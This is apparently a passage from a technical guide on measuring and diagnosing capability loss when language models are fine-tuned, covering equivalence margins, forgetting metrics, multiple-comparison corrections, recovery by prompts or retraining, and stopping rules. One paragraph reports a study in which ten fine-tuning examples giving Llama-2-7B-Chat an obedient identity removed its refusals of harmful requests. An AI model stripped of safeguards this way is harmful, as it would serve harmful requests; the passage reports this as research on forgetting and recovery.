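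In the 1,000-question example, the 90% interval for the drop runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the result fails with a margin of two points and passes with a margin of five. With the larger margin, the drop is both statistically significant and small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on puzzles in English and Korean, reports the same combination for four models. McNemar tests found differences between their scores in the two languages, but these were at most 4.8 points, well inside the study's margin of ten.

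The verdict can depend on the choice of margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs by their loss. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the scores can therefore often get the answer they want. *PRISM* (2026) uses a margin of seven points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known, and rightly labels that analysis exploratory. Yuan, by contrast, fixed a margin of five points before the confirmatory DPO run produced any data.

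Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a margin set in advance. Singh also collected from public records 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In about 71% of them, the data could establish neither a difference nor equivalence within two points.

Singh used the flip rates in those records to calculate how many questions each benchmark needs for a margin of two points. MMLU needs 2,164 and GPQA only 749, although GPQA is harder, because typically 14% of answers flipped on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA. A one-point margin needs four times as many. These sample sizes give 80% power for the test for a drop alone, although Singh attributes that power to the two-sided method. When both tests have to pass, the power is 60%, and reaching 80% on MMLU takes about 3,000 questions. All these figures assume that the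 true change is zero. If the true loss is one point, showing that it is below two takes four times as many questions.

### Counting losses and gains separately

A model's score can barely change even when it gets many questions wrong that it used to get right. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of those it got a different set of questions right.

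Harmon and colleagues argue that such losses matter because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore report both forgetting, the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, and backward transfer, the share that went from wrong to right. The net change in the score is backward transfer minus forgetting.

On multiple-choice tests, some flips are only lucky guesses that didn't repeat. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that went from right to wrong by chance as

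$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training and $k$ is the number of options. They subtract this from the raw forgetting, and set the result to zero if it would be negative. The estimate for chance gains is the same.

Harmon and colleagues give the example of a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. The first factor, the share of questions the model got right by luck, is $0.20/3 = 0.067$. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 0.30 gives 0.02, so the corrected forgetting is 8%. They report "about 6%" in both the 2025 preprint and the final ICLR 2026 version, but that figure doesn't match their formula.

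The formula can also remove too little. Suppose an unchanged model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest afresh each time, scoring 70%. It gets 10% of the questions right by luck, and three-quarters of those guesses will be wrong next time, so 7.5% of all questions go from right to wrong. The formula removes only $0.10\times 0.30 = 3\%$, because it uses the error rate over all questions instead of the error rate on guesses. The unchanged model would appear to have forgotten the remaining 4.5%.

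In practice, the error may be smaller, since models often repeat their guesses. Harmon and colleagues suspect that Intellect-2, a reasoning model, barely differs from the model it started from, and its corrected forgetting was 1.3%. They also tried counting only flips that held across two random seeds, and the results correlated highly with the corrected measure. Still, a corrected loss of a few percent is hard to distinguish from noise unless the developer also reruns the baseline and compares the two runs.

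They applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, with at least three seeds for each dataset. Below 10% they call forgetting low, from 10 to 20% moderate, and above that high. These are the corrected totals for some of the smaller models:

| Training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
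| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, much varied data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, much code data | Nemotron Code 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |

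Training on a narrow subject generally caused more forgetting than training on a mixture. Some of the apparent loss in the code models came from answers placed inside program code, where the grader could miss them. Larger models forgot less after instruction tuning, but after more pretraining on code the losses showed no clear trend with model size, at 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% from the smallest Qwen model to the largest. Averaging the weights of two checkpoints did not reliably prevent forgetting.

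In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found a consistent difference between supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues did not, but the released models they compared also differed in their data and starting checkpoints. *RL's Razor* is better evidence about the training method because it compares the same model trained both ways on the same tasks.

The results for instruction tuning vary widely by subject:

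| Subject | Qwen2.5 7B, lost / gained | Llama 3.1 8B, lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.5% / 5.2% | 25.3% / 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 15.0% / 7.5% | 20.6% / 10.8% |
| Science and technology | 5.4% / 11.9% | 5.9% / 15.1% |
| Maths (multiple choice) | 4.2% / 19.0% | 7.3% / 19.3% |
| All subjects | 8.2% / 11.0% | 10.8% / 11.4% |

Llama's overall gains and losses nearly cancel out, but it lost a quarter of the culture questions. The category names are imprecise. The culture category consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and the general knowledge category includes a task about counting objects.

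Some of the maths gains may come from the prompts, because the chat models reasoned step by step on MMLU and the pretrained models did not. The chat models had also had both supervised and preference tuning, so the table can't separate their effects. If these models' flip rates are typical, a developer who compares a chat model with its pretrained version should expect about 20% of answers to flip, and would need about 12,400 questions to detect a one-point drop.

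### Twenty checkpoints and ten tests

A 5% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms during a training run because it applies to every comparison. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints on ten benchmarks, about ten of the 200 comparisons will show a significant drop even if tuning has changed nothing.

These false alarms tend to cluster because every comparison uses the same baseline. If the baseline scored high on one benchmark by chance, all 20 checkpoints may look worse on it. Several declines in a row are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Averaging several runs of the baseline reduces this problem.

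The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *PRISM* applied it to five claims of equivalence, testing each at the 1% level. With 200 comparisons, a drop would need a p-value below 0.00025. The chance of any false alarm during the run is then at most 5%, but the test misses far more real regressions. With 6,200 questions and 10% of answers flipping, the chance of detecting a one-point drop at a given checkpoint falls from 80% to about 16%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 18,700 questions. Holm's method, which relaxes the threshold slightly after each significant result, gives the same protection against false alarms and misses slightly fewer regressions, but it helps little when only one or two skills have declined.

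Another approach is to combine the benchmarks into one test per checkpoint, which cuts the expected false alarms from ten to one. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks. It works best when a model has declined a little everywhere, but a three-point loss on one of ten equally large benchmarks becomes a loss of only 0.3 points.
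- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a drop and uses simulation to check how often luck would produce one that strong somewhere. It works best when a single skill has declined.
- Fisher's method combines the p-values from all the benchmarks and falls between the other two.

The max-drop test is a good choice for preference tuning, which can damage one skill while leaving the others intact.

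The developer can also keep the 5% threshold and retest with new questions after each alarm. An unchanged model has a 5% chance of failing each test, so it fails both about once in every 400 comparisons, which averages half a false alarm over the whole run. If both tests have 80% power, a model with a real one-point drop has a 64% chance of failing both, compared with a 16% chance of being caught under Bonferroni's correction. The second set of questions has to be new because a model that scored low on the first set by chance could score low on it again.

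When a checkpoint must pass equivalence tests on all ten skills before release, the developer can run each test at the 5% level, because requiring every pass doesn't increase the risk of approving a model with an unacceptable loss. But it does make good models fail more often. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a model that has lost nothing passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes a little over twice as many questions on every benchmark.

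## Finding out what a drop consists of

A developer who has confirmed a drop still needs to know whether the model has lost a skill, stopped using it, or only changed the form of its answers. A sensible order is to recheck the saved answers first, then generate new ones with different settings or prompts, and retrain the model only if the drop is still unexplained.

The baseline needs the same checks as the tuned model. Suppose tuning lowers a score from 80 to 65, and adding worked examples to the prompt raises the tuned model's score to 78. If the baseline still scores 80 with the examples, they have closed most of the gap. If it scores 93, the gap is still 15 points, and the examples have only made the test easier for both models.

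### Reading and regrading the answers

The developer starts by reading the answers that flipped from right to wrong and sorting them by cause, such as wrong content, an unexpected format, an answer cut off at the token limit, or a refusal. A random sample of about 50 is enough to find the main cause, but not its exact share. If 40% of the sampled answers failed because of their format, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 54%.

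Answers that flipped from wrong to right are also worth reading. If tuning caused 12 answers to be cut off at the token limit but allowed 11 others to finish, the limit explains almost none of the drop.

Harmon and colleagues found several faults this way that the scores did not reveal. When the options in a multiple-choice question were numbers, some models trained on code replied with a number instead of the letter. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct's extensive apparent forgetting across many subjects came from ignoring the prompt, and the model sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Harmon and colleagues warn that even their corrected measure of forgetting may reflect a failure to get the answer out of the model.

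Next, the developer regrades both models' answers with a rule that ignores differences of form. Yuan used a grader that sorts each answer as an exact match, a match after standardising the form, a wrong answer, or a format break. For section numbers, the rule ignores the word "Item" and any title after the number, but keeps the letter. A rule that dropped the letter would accept "Item 7" when the correct answer is "Item 7A", which is a different section of a company's annual report.

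If regrading restores the score, the model still produces the right content. The change may still cause problems, because a program that reads the answers may need the old format, as with the code that GPT-4 wrapped in formatting marks. The timing of the rule also matters, because a developer who writes one after seeing the final scores can excuse almost any failure. Yuan wrote the rule after a pilot run and froze it before the main runs.

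### Longer answers and refusals

If many of the failed answers stop at the token limit, the developer can raise the limit for both models and regenerate those answers. If the score recovers, the model can still solve the problems but now needs more tokens. This doesn't prove that the skill is as strong as before, since the extra tokens may also give the model more chances to correct its mistakes. Raising the limit won't help a model that repeats itself in a loop.

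Saved answers can sometimes rule out the token limit as the cause of a format break. Yuan allowed 16 tokens in the routing task, which asks for one of five fixed labels, each three to six tokens long. Midway through the runs, 6 of the 251 format breaks hit that limit. The grader required the answer to begin with a label, so a longer limit could not have made those outputs valid.

The developer measures the effect of refusals by comparing both models on the questions that the tuned model attempted. Suppose the baseline gets 80 of 100 questions right, while the tuned model refuses 15 and gets 65 of the other 85 right. If the baseline got 67 of those 85 right, refusals account for 13 points of the 15-point drop and worse answers for two. Comparing the tuned model's 65 out of 85 (76%) with the baseline's 80% would overstate the effect of worse answers, because the questions the tuned model refused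 were easier than average.

Counting refusals doesn't show whether the model could still have answered, so the developer can reword the refused questions, or add an instruction that they are legitimate, and see how many the model then gets right. There is some reason to expect that default behaviour can be recovered, because when Thede and colleagues applied DPO after supervised tuning, scores recovered most clearly in the WILL group of tests, which includes refusals.

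### What a better prompt can recover

Adding a few worked examples or a direct instruction to the prompt tests whether the model still has the skill but no longer uses it by default. Harmon and colleagues found that the Qwen coder models sometimes answered a question, such as who was the US president, and then continued with program code. Worked examples reduced this problem.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) offered an explanation for such cases. A model has to infer from the prompt which task to perform, and Harmon and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that fine-tuning skews this inference rather than erasing capabilities. For example, a model tuned on customer-service conversations might treat a French sentence as a message to answer when the user wanted a translation. A clearer prompt could then recover the skill. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues,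 2026) cites the same work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a recovery of this kind in commercial models. GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice when a user wanted support. The researchers tested 30 scenarios with and without an instruction to reflect, validate and give advice only if asked. The instruction restored the behaviour, according to more than one judge model. They conclude that GPT-5 can still hold back but doesn't do so by default. They don't claim that any particular part of its training was responsible.

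If prompting recovers a skill, that is good evidence that the model still has it, but users who write ordinary prompts still don't benefit from it. If the developer can add the missing instruction to the system prompt, they can fix this without training. They should then rerun the whole capability suite, because a small prompt change can damage coding, as happened with Anthropic's brevity instruction.

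If three solved translations restore a model's translation score, the model may have learned part of the skill from those examples. A useful control is to show it examples in the same format from an unrelated subject. If these restore the score just as well, the format was probably the problem.

A prompt that fails to restore the score proves much less, because the developer may simply not have found the right one.

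### Brief retraining

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, found a large loss that a few training steps could repair but prompting could not. Sheikh trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems. The "drilled" copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the "once-trained" copy on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of held-out competition problems.

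Sheikh trained both copies further on everyday instructions, with 20 updates at three times the earlier learning rate. When left to answer freely, neither copy still reasoned before answering, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. Sheikh then began each response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The once-trained copy scored 94.7%, and the drilled copy scored 59.3%. The free answers had hidden most of this 35-point gap, showing a difference of less than 10 points.

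Next, Sheikh added the word "Wait" whenever the drilled copy stopped early or gave no final answer. Adding the word recovered 41% of the copy's extra loss, but only 6.5% in a harsher version where the later training rewarded bare answers. Under a rule Sheikh had set in advance, these results counted as evidence of lost competence.

Retraining overturned that conclusion. Five updates, using 160 solutions to new problems, closed 98% of the gap between the copies. To check that the solutions had not just taught the model maths, Sheikh tried 20 updates on answers to chat prompts that showed the format of reasoning with almost no mathematics. These also closed 98% of the gap, and 97% in the harsher version. The model had kept its mathematical ability, although users would have found it much worse before this retraining.

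Sheikh used supervised tuning rather than preference tuning, and did it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so some recovery was always possible. Sheikh did not test whether a model with all its weights tuned would recover as easily.

The speed of relearning is more informative when compared with a control. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes experiments that used fine-tuning to remove models' ability to write stories with a twist, then trained the ability back. The models needed fewer examples to relearn it than a control model needed to learn it, and they reached a lower loss. Without a control, a developer can't tell a recovered skill from one that is easy to learn. An early pretraining checkpoint that never had the skill could serve as the control.

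A skill that doesn't recover after a few updates will take more effort to repair, but it isn't necessarily lost, since more data or a different learning rate might restore it.

### Hidden facts and erased facts

Retraining can't teach a model an answer that is neither in the retraining data nor deducible from it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used this idea to distinguish facts a model still stores but fails to produce from facts it has lost. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about those people. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

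At each checkpoint, Zheng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The copy scored nearly 100% just after the collapse and 96% at the end, when the model's accuracy without retraining was about 20%. Since the facts were invented, the copy could not have inferred the held-out answers from the retraining half. Only about four points of the 80-point drop therefore looked like erased knowledge. They call the rest spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task.

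They report a similar recovery for safety. Ten training examples that gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a new, obedient identity cut its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals then raised it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biography test provides, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score 100%. A developer who repeats the experiment should test harmless requests as well.

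Palit and colleagues explain how a model can keep a fact but stop giving it as an answer. They pretrained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate pools. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's pool. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined.

Their explanation is that the new questions resemble the old ones and all have answers from one pool, so training pushes the model toward that pool whatever the question. They split the change in an old fact's logits since the start of the new training into two parts:

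$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change over old facts of the same type, such as home towns, and $v_a(t)$ is the change specific to fact $a$.

Suppose the right answer starts with a logit of 8, another answer from the old pool has 5, and an answer from the new pool has 4. A common shift that lowers the old pool by 3 and raises the new pool by 3 changes these to 5, 2 and 7. The model now gives the answer from the new pool, but subtracting the shift would restore the right one. If a fact-specific change has lowered the right answer by another 4, subtracting the shift leaves it at 4, which is below the other old-pool answer at 5, so the model still answers incorrectly.

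When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, a strong common shift makes them harder to tell apart, so further training reduces the shift and the model recovers even without the subtraction.

Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. The model regained old facts during training on invented people, but not during training on real products and their manufacturers. They suggest that the kind of product hints at its manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. Removing the largest single component of each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, whereas removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Because this edit involves no training examples, relearning can't explain the recovery. The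 edit also made the model worse at the new facts.

Both studies trained models on new facts or tasks, not preferences. Preference data also push many answers toward a particular tone and length, so a similar shift is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

### Answers that come and go during training

A model can also find an answer partway through a run and lose it again, which a comparison of the baseline with the final checkpoint would miss. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, call this temporal forgetting. They trained Qwen models on 4,000 maths problems, using either supervised tuning or GRPO, and tested eight checkpoints from each run. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model after GRPO:

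| Benchmark | Right at the final checkpoint | Right at some checkpoint | Found and then lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% |
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% |

The last figure ranged from 6.4% to 56.1% across models and benchmarks. The paper's abstract calls it a share of the final errors, but the paper defines it as a share of all questions. The highest figure comes from a model that answered 25.3% of GPQA questions correctly at the end, so the lost answers made up about 75% of its errors.

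That figure is weak evidence of forgetting because GPQA is a four-option test. A model that knew nothing and made a new random guess at each of eight checkpoints would answer 90% of questions correctly at least once, but only 25% correctly at the final checkpoint. Its temporal forgetting score would be the difference, 65%, which is higher than any that Li and colleagues report. The maths results are more convincing because lucky guesses are rare, but a single answer per checkpoint can still change between right and wrong when a problem is near the limit of the model's ability.

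Li and colleagues provide better evidence by sampling many answers. With 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 competition problem, spreading the attempts over eight checkpoints instead of using only the final one raised the chance of at least one success by more than 19 percentage points. The earlier checkpoints could therefore solve some problems that the final one rarely or never solved.

*RLoop* (2025) also reports forgetting with repeated sampling. With 32 answers per question, the share of problems that one checkpoint could solve and a later one could not was often above 10% and reached 35%. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), models trained with ordinary GRPO got about 190 of the roughly 500 problems they had solved earlier in the run wrong. A method that reviews old problems reduced this to about 155.

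*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports the strictest test. With 320 attempts per problem, a model solved 91 of 150 problems at step 50 of reinforcement learning but only 58 of those at step 275. The researchers gave the later checkpoint up to 2,048 attempts at each of the 33 lost problems, and it solved none of them, though it solved all 33 matched control problems within 64 attempts.

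If a model fails 2,048 independent attempts at a problem, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.15%. That rules out bad luck as the cause of the loss, but a different prompt or brief retraining might still bring the solutions back. A developer can run the same test on the flipped questions, with far fewer attempts, before concluding that a model can no longer answer them.

These studies all involve reasoning training rather than preference tuning, but they are a reason to save answers from intermediate checkpoints.

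### Several signals from the same DPO runs

Yuan measured several signals on the same preference-tuning runs. Yuan started from an SFT checkpoint of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and ran DPO eight times with different random seeds, for 180 steps each. Of the 549 training pairs, 378 favoured a long analytical answer over a shorter one with the numbers, dates and section references removed. The other 171 favoured a correct call to a software tool over the same call with the wrong tool name.

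There were three tests, each with 160 questions. Extraction asked for a company's stock-market ticker, a section number and a filing date. The JSON task asked for a tool call, and routing asked for one of the five labels. Yuan also measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | Change in log-probability, nats per token |
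|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −1.47 |

Only extraction passed the equivalence test with a five-point margin.

Reading the JSON failures helps to explain them. Across the eight runs, the model gave 45 wrong answers where the baseline had been right. In 35 of these it gave the wrong ticker, in seven it chose the wrong tool, and in only three it broke the format. The preference pairs contrasted tool names but kept the tickers identical, which may be why most of the errors involved tickers. The errors came from just 17 questions, so the runs tended to fail on the same ones.

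Routing failed in two ways. Sometimes the model invented a label, such as `TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2`, in the same capital-letter style as the real ones. At other times it chose a valid label that was wrong for the question. The balance between these errors changed during training:

| Average reward margin | Correct | Invalid label | Wrong valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (step 20) | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
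| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.73 (end) | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

By step 20 the model was choosing the wrong valid label 14.8% of the time, compared with a total error rate of 6.25% at baseline. Invalid labels came later and then partly subsided. Between the third row and the end, accuracy rose by 4.9 points, but only because invalid labels fell by 9.0 points. Wrong choices rose by 4.1 points over the same period, so the model was still getting worse at choosing among the labels.

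Format breaks can't explain most of the final drop in accuracy. Counting every invalid label as correct would raise accuracy only to 74.2%, almost 20 points below the baseline.

Final routing accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9% across runs. On the JSON task, one run fell to 76.9% midway through training and was back at 95.6% by the next saved checkpoint. A developer with a single run could therefore get a very different impression of how serious the damage was, depending on the run.

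### Why the signals disagreed

The log-probabilities ranked the three tasks correctly but were a poor guide to how much accuracy each one lost. Routing's correct answers lost only 1.4 times as much log-probability per token as the JSON answers, but its accuracy fell almost nine times as far. Yuan used greedy decoding, so a fall in a correct token's probability changes the answer only if another token becomes more probable than it. If a correct token falls from 90% to 32%, the model still outputs it when no other token has more than 20%, but not when one has 50%.

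Yuan suggests that the rigid structure of a JSON call helps the model stay on course. That can't be the whole explanation, because the extraction answers are also JSON and lost far less log-probability.

The log-probability of correct answers can fall even as their margin over wrong answers grows. On extraction, Yuan also scored answers with the wrong section or ticker. Depending on the run, log-probability fell by 0.10 to 0.23 nats per token for the correct answers and by 0.34 to 0.47 for the wrong ones.

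Yuan measured KL divergence only on the correct extraction answers, where it rose from 0.022 to about 0.08 nats per token and then levelled off. This fits the small change in extraction, but it doesn't measure how far the model had moved on routing questions.

The reward margin depended heavily on numerical precision. It reached about 7 with the four-bit weights used in training but only 3 on the unquantised copy. The gap also varied with the kind of pair: the four-bit margin was 3.4 times the unquantised one for held-out pairs that differed in style, but only 1.2 times for tool-call pairs. A margin limit chosen at one precision therefore can't be carried over to another.

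This is what an observer might have concluded from each signal alone:

| Signal | Reading | Likely conclusion | What the other measurements showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | Rose to about 7, or 3 on the unquantised copy | Training is going well | Routing lost 30 points |
| Probability of chosen answers | Almost unchanged at the end | Tuning has done no damage | JSON and routing both got worse |
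| Strict extraction score | 61.6% midway | Extraction has collapsed | 98.8% of the answers had the right content |
| Lenient extraction score | Down 0.55 points at the end | The model has kept its skills | This was true only of extraction |
| Routing accuracy | Rose from 58.7% to 63.6% late in the run | The model is recovering | Wrong choices were still increasing |
| Log-probability of correct answers | Down 1.04 nats on JSON and 1.47 on routing | The two tasks have suffered similar damage | Accuracy fell by 3.5 and 30 points |
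| KL on extraction | About 0.08 nats per token, then flat | The model has barely moved | Yuan did not measure KL on routing |

The study has limits beyond its use of one small, lightly tuned model and synthetic preferences. The preference pairs were easy to tell apart, and all three tests required a strict format. At least half of the extraction questions shared a company and section with the preference data, so familiarity may have protected that skill. Yuan also did not run DPO without the term that keeps the chosen answers likely, so we can't tell from the results which part of the training caused the damage.

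The comparison between signals also has a weakness, because they come from the same runs but not from exactly the same model. Yuan generated the answers with four-bit weights but measured the log-probabilities and KL in the table on the unquantised copy. Two of the eight seeds had also appeared in the pilot, though leaving them out did not change any of the three verdicts.

Yuan also did not try to recover the routing skill, so the wrong labels could come from suppressed or erased knowledge. Comparing the probabilities of the five valid labels directly would take little compute and would show whether the model still ranks the right one first when it can't invent a label. If it doesn't, the next step would be to try worked examples, then a few updates on routing questions that are not in the test.

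## Setting stopping rules and choosing a checkpoint

A developer who has confirmed a drop and found its cause still has to decide whether to continue the run and which checkpoint to keep. A stopping rule is a condition for making that decision, fixed in advance because the reward is usually still rising when a skill starts to decline, which gives the developer a reason to train a little longer.

### Five kinds of rule

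| Rule | What the developer sets | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length: stop after a set number of steps | The number of steps | The best number changes with the model, the data and the learning rate |
| KL cap: stop when KL from the reference model passes a limit | The limit, the prompts, and the direction and unit of KL | A change of tone can use up the budget, while a small change can ruin a skill |
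| Limit per skill: stop when any skill has fallen too far below the baseline | A limit and a test size for each skill | It can't protect untested skills, and with many tests some will cross the limit by chance |
| Declines in a row: stop when a score has fallen $k$ times running | $k$, the score, and the interval between tests | It ignores the size of the falls |
| Finish the run and keep the best checkpoint | How often to save, and which score decides | The best score is partly luck, and the run uses all the planned compute |

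Stopping after a fixed number of steps is the easiest rule to follow, but a number that suits one model may not suit another. *RecurSE* (2026), a study of training models to act as judges, found that a Qwen model did best between steps 130 and 140 and a Gemma model between steps 160 and 170. At step 200, the score was 5.51 points below the best checkpoint's in one comparison and 0.95 points below in another.

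Short pilot runs can also miss the best settings. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compared many DPO settings on three Llama models. For the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, the settings that led after 400 steps, about a fifth of a full run, also finished first. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the eventual winner didn't take the lead until step 1,400.

Finishing the run before choosing a checkpoint avoids stopping during a temporary dip, such as the one in Yuan's JSON task. But the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

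*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measured how much the choice of checkpoint affects scores in reinforcement learning for reasoning. Average scores were 1.7 to 2.0 points higher when each benchmark's score came from its own best checkpoint than when every model was tested after the same amount of training. Some of that difference may reflect real peaks in performance, but a released model is a single checkpoint. A developer should pick one checkpoint using one set of questions and report its score on another.

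### EvalStop and its simulated runs

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the consecutive-decline rule in *EvalStop*, which they designed for cloud platforms, where stopping a bad run frees its processors for other customers. The software counts consecutive declines in each run's test score and resets the count to zero whenever the score doesn't fall. When the count reaches $k$, normally 2, the software ends the run and keeps the best checkpoint.

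They compared this with a rule that stops when the training loss levels off (improving by less than 2% over three checkpoints) and with stopping every RLHF run at a fixed point:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop at 50% or 65% of the run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Precision here is the share of stopped runs that really were overoptimising, and recall is the share of overoptimising runs that the rule stopped.

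Zhang and colleagues simulated the runs instead of training language models, and they built the pattern that the rule is meant to detect into the simulation. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the test score rose to a peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, it kept rising, with some noise, until the end. The loss levelled off at about the same time in both groups, so a rule based on loss could not distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the main missing test is to apply the rule to records of real training runs.

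The false-alarm rates also need correcting. A rule that stops every RLHF run has a false-alarm rate of 100% among healthy RLHF runs, but the paper gives 64.5%. That figure fits if the calculation also counts other kinds of fine-tuning job, which the rule never stops. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the false-alarm rate works out to about 2.3% for the rule that stops after two declines in a row and about 38% for the loss rule. The loss rule's recall is the same, so it stopped good and bad runs equally often.

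The results depend on how often the platform tests each run. By default, it tested every 15% of the run, which left only two or three tests after the peak. That explains why $k = 2$ stopped 93 of the 200 jobs and $k = 4$ stopped only two. Testing every 5% saved 24% of the planned compute, compared with 10% at the default interval and less than 1% at a 30% interval.

Noise in the scores also makes detection less reliable. When the standard deviation of each score was 0.05, precision fell to 91% and recall to 89%. At 0.12, they were 81% and 70%. These results are for drops in score of at least 0.10, much larger than the losses of a few points that a developer usually wants to catch during preference tuning.

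### Why flat scores set off the rule

Scores rose in the simulation's healthy runs, which makes two declines in a row unlikely. But a capability suite tests skills that tuning isn't meant to change, so its scores should stay flat in a healthy run.

On a flat run with independent noise, three successive scores are equally likely to come in any of six orders, and one of those orders is a steady fall. So any three successive scores have a one in six chance of setting off the rule with $k = 2$. In general, the chance for $k+1$ successive scores is

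$$\frac{1}{(k+1)!}$$

The chance of a false alarm somewhere in the run is much higher, because every new score gives the rule another opportunity:

| Number of scores in the run | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
| 20 | 97% | 47% |

These figures are for one skill. With ten independent skills and six scores each, at least one false alarm is almost certain when $k = 2$. Testing each skill with more questions doesn't prevent these false alarms, because the rule counts a fall of 0.1 points the same as a fall of 10.

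A stopping rule that ignores the size of a fall also misses some losses. If a score drops from 80 to 60 and then moves between 59 and 61, it may never fall twice in a row, so a rule that requires two consecutive falls would not trigger. Comparing each checkpoint with the baseline and requiring a minimum drop avoids both problems.

Some developers have stopped training after a single decline in score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes saving a checkpoint every 200 steps and at the end of each epoch, having GPT-4-Turbo judge its answers on 253 validation examples, and stopping when the average win rate fell. If the model's quality had not changed and the noise was independent, the next score would still be lower half the time. The win rate also measured only how well the model followed instructions, so this rule could not have detected a loss in translation, for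 example.

### Rules based on KL

In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) automatically ended bad trials while searching for good training settings. A trial ended if KL rose by more than 15% per step for five steps in a row, or if the reward fell by more than 10% per step, or stayed at zero, for five steps.

Five successive rises of 15% double the KL, so this rule detects sudden instability. It would never detect KL growing by 10% a step, even though that growth would multiply KL by more than 100 in 50 steps. Early in a run, it could also be triggered by a harmless rise from 0.001 to 0.002 nats.

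Chen and colleagues found that removing the early-stopping rules lowered the final model's accuracy on school maths problems from 88.2% to 86.4%. This is probably because the search had less time to try other settings. They measured performance on the tasks they were training, so their results don't show that the rules protect other skills.

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, compared stopping rules after the fact on nine runs of on-policy distillation. In this method, a small student model writes answers and a larger teacher model scores every token. It isn't preference tuning, and KL here measures the distance from the teacher, so it falls as the student learns. These are the average results on seven maths and science benchmarks:

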